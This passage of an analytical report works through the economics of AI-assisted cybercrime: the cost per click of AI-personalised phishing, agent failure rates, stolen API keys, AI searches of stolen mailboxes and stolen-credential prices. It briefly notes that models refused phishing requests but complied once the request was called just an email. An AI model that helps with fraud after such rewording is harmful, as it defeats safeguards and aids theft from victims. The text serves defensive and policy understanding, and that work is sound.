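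At 0.27%, each AI email in the 2024 experiment would earn about 19 cents. An email costs 63 cents at US wages, so it would lose money. At the Russian wage it costs 14 cents, which leaves a profit of about $3 an hour instead of the $94.80 in the table.

The rate depends heavily on what the criminal asks for, as Storm's other campaigns show. When the emails led to a program that stood in for malware, about 8% of visitors ran it, some 30 times the share who tried to buy medicines. Running a program costs the visitor nothing at the time, and typing a password into a fake login page is probably more like that than like spending $100. But a password is worth less than a sale, since most accounts hold little or nothing to steal.

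The betting-site fraud provides a rough check on that second step, since the thieves took an average of $10 for each account they got into. At that rate, a click would be worth $3.20 only if about one in three people who clicked handed over a working login. That is possible, but the betting thieves started with people known to gamble at one site, and a phisher with a general list would probably get less from each account.

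Kanich and colleagues strongly warn other researchers against using their conversion rates to justify assumptions in any other context, and spam for medicines in 2008 is a poor guide to spear phishing now. The marketing figures are no better a guide, and they come from businesses that customers have reason to trust. The journal version of the Heiding study also cites a 2016 simulation by Konradt and colleagues, in which phishing was so unprofitable that only people with a strong taste for risk would take it up. The 2024 experiment establishes that AI greatly reduces the cost of getting a click, but not that a click is worth $3.20.

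### A test on thousands of people

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 7,741 people at one university. The university ran the test as part of its security training and had warned staff a week earlier to expect phishing. The attackers started with only each person's email address.

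Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, searched for information about each person and wrote the emails. About 10% of recipients clicked on these, compared with about 4% for generic emails, whether written by a person or a model. Of 100 people who received a personalized email written by a person, 24 clicked. People again did much better than AI, but these models were much smaller than the ones in the 2024 experiment, and the researchers did not try to find the best model or instructions.

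The costs were low even compared with those in the earlier study. The models produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours on one graphics processor. Renting the processor at $2 an hour and spending $20 on web searches brings the total to $120, or just under three cents per email. Writing the 100 emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, or about seven minutes each. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes, about five times as long, so the saving in any such study depends partly on how thorough the human is.

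Adding the one-cent domain charge from the earlier study gives the cost of each click:

| Email | Share who clicked | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written once | 4% | $0.24 |
| Personalised by AI | 10% | $0.40 |
| Personalised by hand, global average wage | 24% | $1.16 |
| Personalised by hand, US wage | 24% | about $17 |

With AI, a click is over 40 times cheaper than with a person on a US wage, but only about three times cheaper than with someone on the global average wage. Estimates of the savings from AI therefore depend as much on the assumed wage as on the technology, and many criminals live where wages are low.

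Generic emails, which need no agent, produce the cheapest clicks. Personalising an email costs three cents more and raises the chance of a click by about six percentage points, so each extra click costs around 50 cents. This is profitable if a click is worth $3.20, but not if it is worth 26 cents, as in the Storm campaign. A criminal with unlimited addresses and a low-value fraud would do better to keep sending everybody the same email.

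Personalising emails can be worth the extra cost when the number of possible targets is fixed. The researchers sent AI-personalised emails to 3,310 people and got 330 clicks. Generic emails would have got about 136, and personalisation added only about $100 to the cost. If an attacker wants to break into one particular organisation and a single login could be worth thousands of dollars, that extra cost hardly matters.

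Combining the two sets of results gives a harsher test of the profit model. With a 10% click rate, a 0.27% conversion rate and $136 per success, an AI email earns 3.6 cents. It costs four cents to write and send, so the criminal loses money even if all the labour is free. This shows that cheap emails are not automatically profitable, but it is not an estimate of what phishers earn, because the figures come from different settings.

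Spending more on research may not help either. People with the most information about them online were significantly less likely to click on the AI's emails. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased it and strayed from it, so the emails contained fewer recognisable details. A larger model might use the material better, at a higher price.

### Failed runs and longer jobs

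Models do not always finish the job, and the criminal pays for failures too. If every run costs the same, then

cost per success = cost per run ÷ share of runs that succeed

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had five models write phishing emails based on people's public Instagram posts. They didn't send the emails to those people, so success means only that a model produced a usable email. In 105 runs per model, GPT-4 succeeded 94% of the time and Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model, 60% of the time. At Gemma's success rate, a usable email costs two-thirds more than a single attempt. The paper gives a cost of 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, but the prices and text lengths it reports work out at about 1.2 cents for GPT-4, or 1.25 cents after allowing for failures. Either amount is trivial. These were also older models, and a criminal can discard a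 bad draft and ask for another.

Failures cost more when an agent has to operate a website. Suppose an agent needs 30 steps to get through an account and completes each one correctly 98% of the time. It will finish about 55% of its runs. If each run costs 20 cents, an invented price, each finished job costs 37 cents. If someone also spends a minute checking every run, at $12 an hour, the cost doubles to 73 cents.

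If an agent's mistake triggers a security check and the bank locks the account, the thief loses the login as well as the 20 cents. Stealer logs often sell for $10 to $50, so an unreliable agent may be an expensive way to save labour on the better ones. Thieves have more reason to try it on cheap logins that nobody would otherwise have opened.

Phone fraud has different costs because a call takes time whether or not it succeeds. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes two systems that automate such conversations. ViKing, by Figueiredo and colleagues, connects a language model to synthetic speech and a telephone line. In controlled experiments, it obtained sensitive information at substantial rates. Badhe's ScamAgent remembers earlier parts of a conversation and breaks a fraud into smaller steps.

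An AI agent saves money on each call only if the human caller it replaces earns enough. In an invented example, speech and model use cost ten cents a minute, so a five-minute call costs 50 cents. The same call costs a dollar with a human caller who earns $12 an hour, but 19 cents with one who earns $2.25. If one call in 20 succeeds, each success costs $10 with AI, $20 with the first caller and less than $4 with the second. At those prices, a fraudster with access to cheap labour would use AI for other reasons, such as speaking more languages or making hundreds of calls at once without hiring and training anybody.

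### Falling prices and downloadable models

Any price for model use goes out of date quickly. To see how much a falling price would matter, suppose, as an invented example, that the same work becomes ten times cheaper every year.

The model use that cost four cents in the 2024 experiment would cost less than half a cent within a year, but this would make almost no difference to the criminal. In the calculation above, an email cost 63 cents at US wages, and 58 of those cents paid for a minute of human time. Making the model free would raise the profit from $66 an hour to $68.

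A falling price matters much more for jobs that take an agent many steps. At the same rate, an agent run that cost $2 would cost 20 cents a year later and 2 cents the year after that. In Herley's model, a fall from $2 to 20 cents can make whole groups of poor prospects worth trying. Criminals may instead spend the savings on a better AI model, which would keep the cost per run the same and raise the success rate.

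Besides price, a criminal has to consider that a company selling access to its model can refuse requests and close accounts. In the 2024 experiment, most models refused to write a phishing email, but often complied when the researchers just called it an email. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can monitor its use or withdraw it. Czybik and colleagues assumed that their attacker would use such models to keep the operation secret.

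Criminals who want that secrecy may have to use a weaker model. When Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had language models grade the Instagram-based emails, the graders found the sender credible in under 60% of those written by the two open-weight models and 78% to 88% of those written by the three commercial ones. The difference may not matter much for emails, since small open-weight models more than doubled the click rate in the university test. When a leading company's model becomes better at finding its way around unfamiliar accounts, the company's safeguards can delay criminals' use of that ability only until an open-weight model has it too. Criminals who download a model also need hardware to run it. The small models in the university test ran on a single graphics processor, but larger ones need more computing power, which criminals have to buy or rent.

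### What the criminal still pays for

As AI models get cheaper to use, the other costs of an attempt matter more. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues expect the main difficulty in phishing to move from writing emails back to delivering them. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of sending at one cent per email, because a domain costs about a dollar and can send about 100 emails before spam filters start blocking it. If filters blocked each domain after ten emails, sending would cost ten cents per email, more than twice what the AI cost in 2024.

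The university test avoided this cost because the university set its spam filter to let the emails through. When the researchers ran 3,949 of the emails through the filter, it flagged only one, but they note that repeated sender names would have given the campaign away. Cheap models also help defenders. The journal version of the Heiding study puts the cost of screening 1,000 emails with a language model at $3 to $9, or less than a cent each. But defenders have to screen all incoming mail, including legitimate emails.

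Agents that log in to accounts need proxies, which make the visits appear to come from many different computers. Sellers often charge for proxies by the amount of data transferred, and an agent that loads whole pages transfers far more than a script that only checks a password. If a proxy cost $3 a gigabyte and each account took 20 megabytes (both invented figures), the connection would cost six cents per account, and cheaper AI models wouldn't reduce that cost.

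Criminals who use a commercial AI service also have to replace banned accounts. An account that costs $20 to set up and lasts for 500 attempts adds four cents to the cost of each attempt, or 40 cents if the company bans it after 50. An AI company can therefore make crime more expensive by noticing misuse sooner, even if it doesn't stop every request. It cannot push the cost above that of running an open-weight model if one is good enough for the job.

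Some steps still need a person, such as passing an identity check. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job offers on RentAHuman.ai, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. The median offer was $25 per worker. Eight offers involved credential or account fraud, with a median of $13, and one offered $60 for help with a login code. Workers had filled few of the available places, and it is not known whether anyone was paid these amounts. At the 2024 price, $13 would pay for the AI part of 325 emails, so one small task for a human can cost more than everything the agent does.

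Supervision is the largest of these costs in the phishing figures and the hardest to predict for agents. At US wages, a minute of a person's attention cost 14 times as much as the model use in 2024. A criminal who trusts the agent to work alone saves that minute, but learns of its mistakes only when accounts close or money doesn't arrive.

### When the victim pays for the computing

A criminal can avoid paying for the model by running the agent on a stolen access key, so that the key's owner is charged instead. This saves a few cents per phishing email, but it could save most of the cost of a long agent run.

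A thief who uses a stolen key for computing gives up the money they could have made by selling it. If a key would sell for $100 and can power 1,000 runs before the owner notices, each run costs the thief ten cents in lost income. Using the key may also get it shut off sooner, because a sudden jump in spending is the sign of theft that the owner or the AI company is most likely to notice.

A stolen key makes some otherwise unprofitable attacks worthwhile. Suppose that an agent run costs $2 at the normal price and that searching a certain kind of account yields 50 cents on average. A thief who pays the normal price will leave those accounts alone. With the stolen key, the thief pays ten cents per run and still takes in 50 cents on average. After 1,000 runs, the thief has taken $500 from account holders, and the key's owner owes $2,000. Counting only the money stolen from accounts would miss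 this larger loss, which appears on a company's computing bill.

A spending limit on the key would restore much of the incentive to choose accounts carefully that a thief would have if paying for each run. If the owner had capped the key at $200, it would cover only 100 runs. Each run on a poor account would leave one fewer for searching a better one, so the thief would have to choose the 100 most promising accounts.

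## Can agents take more money from each account they enter?

A thief who searches an account well may get more money from it than the fixed amount used in the cost calculations so far. A mailbox might contain an unpaid invoice, a password to something else or a secret that its owner would pay to protect, and a thief who only sends spam from the mailbox profits from none of these. Until recently a person had to read the mail to find such things, and most mailboxes weren't worth the time.

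### What people do inside stolen accounts

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) uses Google's records to study accounts taken over by a person rather than a program between 2011 and 2014. The hijackers spent an average of three minutes assessing an account's value. They spent another 15 to 20 minutes on accounts that looked promising and abandoned the rest. At the $12 hourly wage used in the earlier examples, assessing an account costs 60 cents and the whole job costs about $4.

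Hijackers relied heavily on the search box, mostly to look for financial information. "Wire transfer" made up 14.4% of their searches and "bank" 11.9%, while "password" made up 0.6%. They then usually wrote to the owner's contacts, pretending that the owner had been robbed abroad and needed a loan. In 65% of cases they sent at most five messages, each to a large number of people. A few hijackers wrote to fewer than ten people and tailored the message more. Bursztein and colleagues suspected that these groups expected higher returns to make up for the extra time.

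Bursztein and colleagues observed five hijackers who worked by hand and kept office hours. They started at the same time each day, took lunch together and were mostly inactive at weekends. At three minutes an account, one hijacker could assess 160 accounts in an eight-hour day, but would have no time left to steal from any of them. Hijacking by hand affected only about nine in every million active users per day. Automated hijacking affected far more people, but the software did the same thing in every account, such as sending spam. The researchers described this as a trade-off between how many accounts a criminal enters and how thoroughly the criminal exploits each one.

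Many people who obtain a password don't spend even those three minutes looking through the account. For *What Happens After You Are Pwnd* (2016), Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini created 100 Gmail accounts for employees of an invented company and leaked the passwords through public websites, criminal forums and malware. They recorded 326 separate visits over seven months. In 224 of them, the visitor logged in and did nothing else. Visitors looked for valuable information in 82 visits and changed the password in 36, and some did both.

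Thieves are probably more interested in the accounts they enter than the 224 visits suggest. The mailboxes contained old company emails and received no new ones, so an experienced thief might have recognised a trap and left. Accounts leaked through malware also drew bursts of searching about 30 and 100 days later, after earlier visitors had logged in without searching. Onaolapo and colleagues thought the first thief might have come back or sold the login to someone who searched more thoroughly.

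*CS114 Jeremiah Onaolapo Talk* describes a larger experiment with 1,008 fake Facebook accounts. The researchers leaked the passwords to about two-thirds of them. Visitors entered 284 in six months, so more than half of the leaked accounts went unopened even though the passwords were free.

These studies show that thieves ignore or barely search many accounts, but not how much money the thieves leave behind. The fake accounts held no money, and Google's researchers could not tell which searches led to a theft.

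### Broad attacks and tailored attacks

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models can end the trade-off that Google's researchers drew. They start from a simple formula for what an attack is worth:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the weakness and developing the attack

An exploit is one use of a security weakness against one victim. Profit per exploit is what remains after subtracting the cost of turning that access into money. Tailoring the attack to each victim brings in more money but has taken more labour, so criminals have either studied a few rich victims or used the same attack on everybody. Ransomware usually takes the second approach, locking every victim's files because most people want their files back, even though many would pay more to protect something else.

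For stolen accounts, it helps to write the cost of reading separately:

profit = N × (m − r) − F

Here N is the number of accounts, m is the average amount taken from each, r is the cost of reading and using each one, and F is the fixed cost. As an invented example, suppose a thief has 10,000 accounts and has already paid the fixed cost. A script that sends spam earns five cents per account at almost no cost, or $500 in total. A person could take an average of $1 per account, but labour would cost $4 per account, so the thief would lose $30,000. An agent that finds half as much as the person, at a cost of 20 cents per account, makes $3,000. The agent can be the best choice without matching a person's judgement, because the thief would never have paid a person to do this work.

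Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to a criminal, since a 10% failure rate reduces the value of an attack by only 10%. The position paper *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that an attacker who can try thousands of targets cheaply needs few successes. But in the invented example, losing 10% of the takings reduces the profit by 17%, because the thief pays for the reading whether or not it leads to a gain. Some mistakes also do the thief more harm than a missed gain. If an agent demands payment over a secret that doesn't exist, the owner learns that someone has been reading their mail.

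### The Enron test

Carlini and colleagues measured what a model can find in about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails became public after it went bankrupt. They compared language models with Google's Sensitive Data Protection, an older kind of tool that companies use to find private data in their own files.

The older tool found slightly more than 300 passwords. Just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct, and searching the whole archive cost $1.50. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were correct, but the search cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the language model was worth using if a password was worth more than 40 cents, or a credit card number more than $4.48. Their rounded totals imply a cost of 20 to 33 cents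 for each extra password, which leads to the same conclusion. They assumed that removing the wrong results cost nothing. This favours the older tool, which produced more of them, but a script can test a password for almost nothing.

Passwords and card numbers are fairly easy to recognise. In a harder test, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly identified a married employee who was having an affair with a colleague. It had to infer from many messages that one correspondent, with whom he discussed groceries, was his wife and that another was his lover. None of the other models they tried could do this reliably. Processing the whole archive would have cost several thousand dollars.

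These are 2025 prices, and the same work has since become much cheaper. Carlini and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o mini recognised passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. The table assumes that prices have kept falling tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, so the work costs about a thirtieth as much after a year and a half. It also assumes that "several thousand dollars" means $3,000.

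| Job | Price in the 2025 test | At a thirtieth of that price |
|---|---|---|
| Finding passwords and card numbers in the whole archive | $60–100 | $2–3 |
| The same, per mailbox | 40–67 cents | 1–2 cents |
| Extra cost of each additional password, compared with the older tool | 20–33 cents | Under 1 cent |
| Working out personal relationships, per mailbox | $20 | 67 cents |

At the lower prices, a thief has little reason to use the older tool. A model can also study someone's relationships across a whole mailbox for about the cost of the three minutes that the hijackers Google studied spent looking over each account. At the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, those three minutes would cost 11 cents, less than the model, but a person can't read over 3,000 emails in that time.

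Blackmail still looks like a poor business on these figures. Finding the one affair in the harder test would have cost $3,000 in 2025 and would cost about $100 at the lower price. Even at the lower price, if one victim in ten paid, each payment would have to exceed $1,000 to cover the search. Other mailboxes may contain more secrets, or secrets worth more, but the thief also has to pay to search the mailboxes that contain nothing useful.

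A language model may be more useful for searching documents in languages the thief can't read. When Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 of the documents into other languages, the older tool found 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth as many as in English. The language model's results varied by no more than 6%. Someone who buys logins in bulk will get mailboxes in many languages, and could now search them all without hiring anyone.

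Searching pictures was much less efficient. The researchers had a model examine a million images from the public web at about one cent each, and 12 contained sensitive financial information, so each useful image cost over $800. A personal phone is a richer source. The 540 photos taken by one of the researchers revealed relatives' dates of birth and details from a medical invoice, though it is not obvious how a thief would make money from either.

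### Which accounts become worth opening

An account is worth opening if the thief can expect to take more from it than it costs to read. As reading gets cheaper, thieves can profit from more of the long tail, the many accounts that each yield very little. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thief has logins for 100,000 mailboxes and can sort them into three groups by their addresses. On average, the 1,000 that belong to company finance staff would yield $20 each, the 9,000 that belong to small businesses would yield $2, and the remaining 90,000 would yield 20 cents.

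| Cost of reading one mailbox | Mailboxes worth opening | Money taken | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| 60 cents | 10,000 | $38,000 | $32,000 |
| 6 cents | 100,000 | $56,000 | $50,000 |

The last step multiplies the number of mailboxes by ten but increases the total stolen by less than half. The average taken from each mailbox drops from $3.80 to 56 cents, even though no mailbox yields less than before. The average loss per account could therefore fall even if agents had increased theft.

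A thief who couldn't tell the groups apart would expect 56 cents from any mailbox, and so would open none of them at a reading cost of 60 cents each and all of them at 6 cents. Even a modest fall in the reading cost could make this thief's business profitable.

The gain depends on how much the least valuable accounts would yield, which nobody seems to have measured. If the 90,000 ordinary mailboxes were worth two cents each, a thief who had to pay six cents to read each one would still not read them. The average may well be close to zero for people who keep only newsletters and receipts in their mail.

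Agents also save time, which matters because stolen access doesn't last. Google's researchers typed 200 fake logins into phishing pages and found that thieves tried 20% of them within half an hour and 50% within seven hours. Agents could read thousands of mailboxes at once, while a person who spent three minutes on each of 10,000 mailboxes would need 500 hours, and many of the passwords would stop working before then.

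An account's contacts are also valuable to hijackers. People in the address books of hijacked accounts were 36 times as likely as other users to have their own accounts hijacked in the next 60 days. Hijackers usually sent the same story to every contact, but an agent could write to each person about something that person had discussed with the account's owner. Carlini and colleagues expect criminals to do this, but didn't test it. In the university phishing test, AI-written personal details more than doubled the click rate, but those emails came from strangers. People may already trust a friend's address enough that tailoring adds less.

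If agents did find more money in each account, phishing would also become more profitable. In Google's sample of phishing pages, 13.7% of visitors filled in the form. Even if they all entered working passwords, thieves would have to take more than $23 from each account for a click to be worth the $3.20 assumed in the 2024 phishing experiment. At the betting site, they took $10 per account.

### Finding money and taking it

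The number of passwords in an email archive is a poor measure of how much a thief could earn from it. The Enron emails date from around 2001, when people emailed each other passwords far more often than they do now, and Carlini and colleagues warn against concluding much from the totals. The archive also comes from a single company where many employees handled large sums. Onaolapo's team filled their fake Gmail accounts with emails from the same archive, so neither experiment shows what thieves or models would find in ordinary people's email today.

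An agent that finds something valuable in an account must also be able to take it. Carlini and colleagues had a model fill in a $500 transfer on a bank's website, which took 11 clicks and seven text entries and cost about $3. But the bank asks customers for a second confirmation before they send money to someone new, so access to the logged-in page would not have been enough to steal the $500.

A model could read messages, look at pictures and send a message on a test Facebook account with each of three methods of controlling the site. These actions are enough for a fraud in which the victim makes the payment. Agents may therefore increase thieves' takings more from mailboxes and social accounts, where the thief has to persuade someone, than from bank accounts, where the thief has to pass the bank's checks.

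Researchers have since automated more of the process in the laboratory. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a model finds a victim's sensitive files and writes a personalised extortion note. Criminals have begun to buy software that reads stolen mailboxes, mostly for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment.

Pieterse (2026), in *AI-powered Phishing-as-a-Service*, examined two kits that let one person manage dozens of stolen business mailboxes. In one, an AI model reads the mail and lists invoices, unpaid balances and the company's steps for approving payments. A person could collect this by hand, but would need far longer than three minutes. Abnormal AI's *EvilTokens* describes another, similar kit, which uses a language model to summarise the financial contents of mailboxes and sends an alert whenever a chosen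 phrase appears. One example phrase is "wire transfer", which was the most common search among the hijackers Google studied over a decade earlier. Morag (2026), in *What is EvilTokens?*, emphasises that the kit's sellers provide analysis of the stolen data as well as access to it.

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that thieves who use an AI company's model for this have to send it the stolen documents. This gives the company a chance to notice. But the first kit Pieterse examined can also run a model on the criminal's own equipment, which removes that chance.

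These kits are good evidence that criminals want help with reading, but much weaker evidence that the help makes money. The security companies that describe the kits also sell protection against such attacks. CyberScoop reports that attacks with EvilTokens rose by 1,380% in early 2026 from a year earlier, but that figure measures attacks, not earnings. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks in the first quarter of 2026, most of them simple, generic messages. It also found that the kind of phishing EvilTokens offers had not yet reached the scale of the main trends.

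Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. It reached fewer than two people per organisation on average, so it could have succeeded without any person or model studying the targets.

The second kit in Pieterse's analysis searches mailboxes by keyword and has no AI features to read them, although its makers seem to have used AI to write the code. Comparing what the two kits' customers earn from similar mailboxes, after paying for the software, would therefore directly test whether AI reading increases takings. Pieterse gives no earnings for either kit.

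## What sets the price of a stolen credential, and how would agents move it?

If agents help thieves take more money from each account, buyers should be willing to pay more for stolen logins. Researchers can see some asking prices and a few sale prices. But those prices also depend on how many logins criminals steal, how many still work and how often sellers cheat.

### What criminals sell

The cheapest product is the bulk list, a file of usernames and passwords leaked from a hacked website. Many of these lists end up free. For *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?* (2017), Thomas, Li and colleagues gathered 1.9 billion leaked usernames and passwords from forums and public websites without buying any.

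Stealer logs cost a little more. Sellers on Russian Market, a leading shop for logs, typically asked about $10 each in the first half of 2025, according to the security company Rapid7. Daily Security Review's *Russian Market Becomes Leading Hub for Stolen Credentials from Info-Stealer Malware* puts the lowest prices there at around $2.

A browser profile is a log with extra details about the victim's computer, such as its language settings and installed fonts. Many services ask for a second proof of identity only when a login comes from an unfamiliar device. Sellers of profiles supply software that makes a thief's browser look like the victim's, so the thief may need only the password.

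Corporate access is a working way into a company's network, often through its remote-work systems. Most listings in 2024 were priced at $500 to $3,000, and a few at more than $10,000, according to the security company Cyberint. In hijacking for hire, the buyer names a person and the seller tries to break into that person's account.

| Product | Price | Period | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk list of leaked passwords | Often free | 2016–2017 | – |
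| Stealer log | About $10 | Early 2025 | Asked |
| Browser profile | $26 on average | 2021 | Listed price of profiles that sold |
| Corporate access | Mostly $500–3,000 | 2024 | Asked |
| Hijacking of a chosen Gmail account | $100–460 | Around 2018 | Paid |

A $10 log may well contain an email password, yet people have paid hijacking services over $400 to break into a single mailbox. Those customers want a particular victim, and a log only has the passwords of whoever's computer happened to get infected.

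### What buyers pay for

The best price data come from one invite-only Russian market for browser profiles. For *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020), Campobasso and Allodi gained access with invitation codes from forum members and recorded about 262,000 profiles dating from December 2017 to March 2020. Prices ranged from $0.70 to $96, and half of the profiles cost $5 or less.

They also recorded which websites each profile in a random sample had logins for, and estimated how much each kind of login added to the price. With other features held constant, a login for a cryptocurrency service added about $10, one for a bank or payment service about $6, one for a shop about $3 and one for a social network less than $2. The kinds of login, the wealth of the victim's country and a few other features together explained 79% of the variation in price.

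Those were asking prices. The market removed profiles from its listings when they sold, so Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, could later measure sales by checking which profiles had disappeared. They did this for 161 days in the first half of 2021. In a sample of 11,357 profiles, 1,193 sold within a day. Allowing for the profiles and days they missed, they estimated that 20,000 to 28,000 of about 98,000 profiles sold, for a total of $540,000 to $715,000.

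At least seven in ten profiles therefore went unsold. Those that sold averaged $26, compared with $21 for all listings, but in Europe the median sale was only $7, compared with $15 for the median listing. Buyers strongly preferred North American victims, who made up 12% of listings and 35% of sales.

The kinds of logins in a profile had little influence on whether it sold, even though they strongly influenced its price. Campobasso and Allodi suggest that most profiles contained enough logins for the buyer's purposes. Another possible reason is that the price already reflected the value of the logins. If a cryptocurrency login is worth $10 and adds $10 to the price, a profile with one is no better a bargain than a profile without.

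In *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019) asked 27 hijacking services to break into 34 Gmail accounts belonging to invented people. Ten services never replied, nine refused, three took the job but did nothing, and five made real attempts. The researchers paid $100 to $460 for each success.

Better defences seem to have made this work more expensive. One service's advertised price for a Gmail account rose from $123 in early 2017 to $384 in October 2018. Another raised its price from $307 to $690 when it discovered that the account also required a code sent by text message. The business was tiny. Google found only 372 accounts that the three most capable services had targeted over seven months.

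### How often a stolen login works

A buyer also has to consider whether the login will work on any account. Thomas and colleagues compared passwords that criminals had collected with the same people's current Google passwords.

| Source of the password | Share that matched the Google password | Odds of hijacking if it matched, compared with a random user |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked list | 6.9% | 12 times |
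| Keylogger (malware that records typing) | 11.9% | 39 times |
| Phishing page | 24.8% | 463 times |

The passwords came from many different services, so the matches in leaked lists mostly reflect password reuse. More of the passwords would presumably have worked on the accounts they were stolen from. The keylogger figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 1,616 accounts.

Even among people whose passwords still worked, phishing victims had 40 times the odds of having their accounts hijacked compared with people in leaked lists (last column). One reason is that 83% of phishing kits also recorded the victim's location, and some collected phone numbers or device details. A thief can use these to pass the checks Google runs on unusual logins. Some of the difference may also come from thieves putting more effort into fresh phishing results than into old lists that thousands of people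 have already tried.

Passwords lost their value slowly. Those from phishing pages in the first half of the study were about as likely to work as those from the second half.

### Why cheating sellers keep prices low

In the chat-room markets of the 2000s, sellers offered stolen card numbers for between 50 cents and $12, even when the cards supposedly gave access to thousands of dollars. Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, asked why anyone would sell at those prices. A thief who could take $2,000 from a card would do that instead of selling the number. If he couldn't, he should have been able to find a buyer who would pay far more than 50 cents.

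Their explanation is that buyers couldn't tell good cards from worthless ones. The economist George Akerlof had described the same problem in the market for used cars, where a bad car is called a lemon. Suppose that the quality of goods is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The owner of an item of quality q will sell it for any price above q, and buyers would pay up to 1.5q. If buyers could see the quality, every item could sell. If they can't, they have to go by the average. At any price p, only owners of items worth less than p will sell, so the average quality is p/2, and buyers will pay no more than

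1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

This is always less than p, so nobody trades, even though there is a willing buyer for every item.

Stolen credentials fit this description even better than cars do. Some sellers, known as rippers, take the money and deliver nothing. Others sell the same login to many people, who then race to empty the account. Herley and Florêncio compare the losses to a tax on every purchase, and estimate how high it might be. If fraud on a working card yields $350 and banks stop 90% of it, the card is worth $35. If cards sell for $3.50 and buyers insist on doubling their money, then, with q now standing for the share of cards that come from rippers,

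$35 × (1 − q) − $3.50 = $3.50

which gives q = 0.8. On these assumptions, four in five cards are worthless. Out of every $3,500 that buyers spend, rippers get $2,800 and honest thieves get $700.

This calculation leaves out the buyer's work and attributes the whole gap between price and value to cheating and the buyer's profit. If trying each card took $10 worth of someone's time, whether or not the card worked, the same prices would imply that only about half of the cards came from rippers. The work and the cheating both lower the price, and an agent that tried the cards for the buyer would reduce the work but not the cheating.

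Herley and Florêncio conclude that successful criminals avoid open markets and deal repeatedly with partners they trust, leaving beginners and cheats to trade with strangers. The goods that reach the open market are easy to steal and hard to turn into money.

They also warn against treating advertised prices as income. The security company Symantec had added up $163 million in asking prices for stolen cards and estimated that the cards could be worth $5.3 billion to criminals, but none of the studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had confirmed any sales. For the profile market, multiplying all the listings in early 2021 by their average price gives about $2.1 million, three to four times what Campobasso and Allodi estimate the market earned.

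Today's markets have partly solved the problem. Russian Market rates its sellers, and Obvane counted only 39 of them in the site's logs section, so a bad reputation is harder to escape there than in an anonymous chat room. Some hijacking services let a third party hold the payment until the job is done. But the security company ReliaQuest found that 85% of the credentials on Russian Market had been leaked or sold before, according to Daily Security Review.

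### The most a buyer would pay

Leaving aside the profit that a buyer might insist on, the most that a stolen credential is worth paying for is

highest bid = (chance it works × money obtainable) − cost of use − risk

The chance that a stolen credential works depends on whether the seller is honest, the login is still valid and the bank lets the payment through. The cost of use is mostly the buyer's time. Risk is the average cost of setbacks such as an arrest or the loss of a mule's account.

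Suppose, with invented figures, that a credential has a 2% chance of yielding $1,000 and takes $10 worth of work to try. Ignoring risk, the highest bid is

2% × $1,000 − $10 = $10

If an agent cuts the cost of using the credential to $2, the buyer can put the $8 saved towards the price, and the highest bid rises to $18.

The effect is proportionally larger for less valuable credentials. If the same login could yield only $400, the expected takings would be $8, and nobody would spend $10 to get them. With an agent, the login is worth up to $6. Agents could therefore create a market for credentials that sellers currently throw away or include for free.

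The $8 rise depends on the buyer having to do the work before learning whether the credential works. If a script could, at almost no cost, rule out the 98% that fail, the buyer would spend $10 only on the successes, which averages 20 cents per credential. The highest bid would already be $19.80 without an agent, and an agent would add just 16 cents.

The prices of bulk lists should therefore hardly change. Software already tests these passwords, and the internet company Cloudflare reports in *Password reuse is rampant* that bots make 95% of login attempts with leaked passwords. Buyers of logs have more work to do. The security company Secureworks, cited in BetaNews' *Dark web market in infostealers is booming*, described extracting the useful data from logs as a difficult manual job, often left to experienced criminals, although tools for it were starting to appear. If agents raise any prices,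 it should be those of mixed logs that someone has to read through.

The formula gives the most a buyer would pay, and the actual price may be much lower. A thief with a million similar logins and few customers will accept almost any price, since copying a file costs nothing.

Sellers can use agents too. If the thief who stole the $1,000 login can run the same agent, the login is worth $18 to the thief as well, and the thief has no reason to sell it for less. By Herley and Florêncio's logic, sellers would keep the logins their agents can exploit and offer the rest. The average quality of the logins for sale would fall, and the average price could fall too, even as thieves made more money.

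### What should happen to prices and sales

Agents could make credentials cheaper to steal and to use, which would push the price in opposite directions. In a simple invented market, buyers want 1,000 − 50p credentials a day at a price of p dollars, and thieves supply 50p. Supply equals demand at $10, with 500 credentials sold a day.

If agents save buyers $8 per credential, each buyer can pay $8 more, and buyers want 1,400 − 50p credentials at a price of p dollars. If agents instead halve the cost of stealing each credential, thieves supply 100p credentials at that price.

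| Change | Price | Credentials sold per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | 500 |
| Cheaper to use | $14.00 | 700 |
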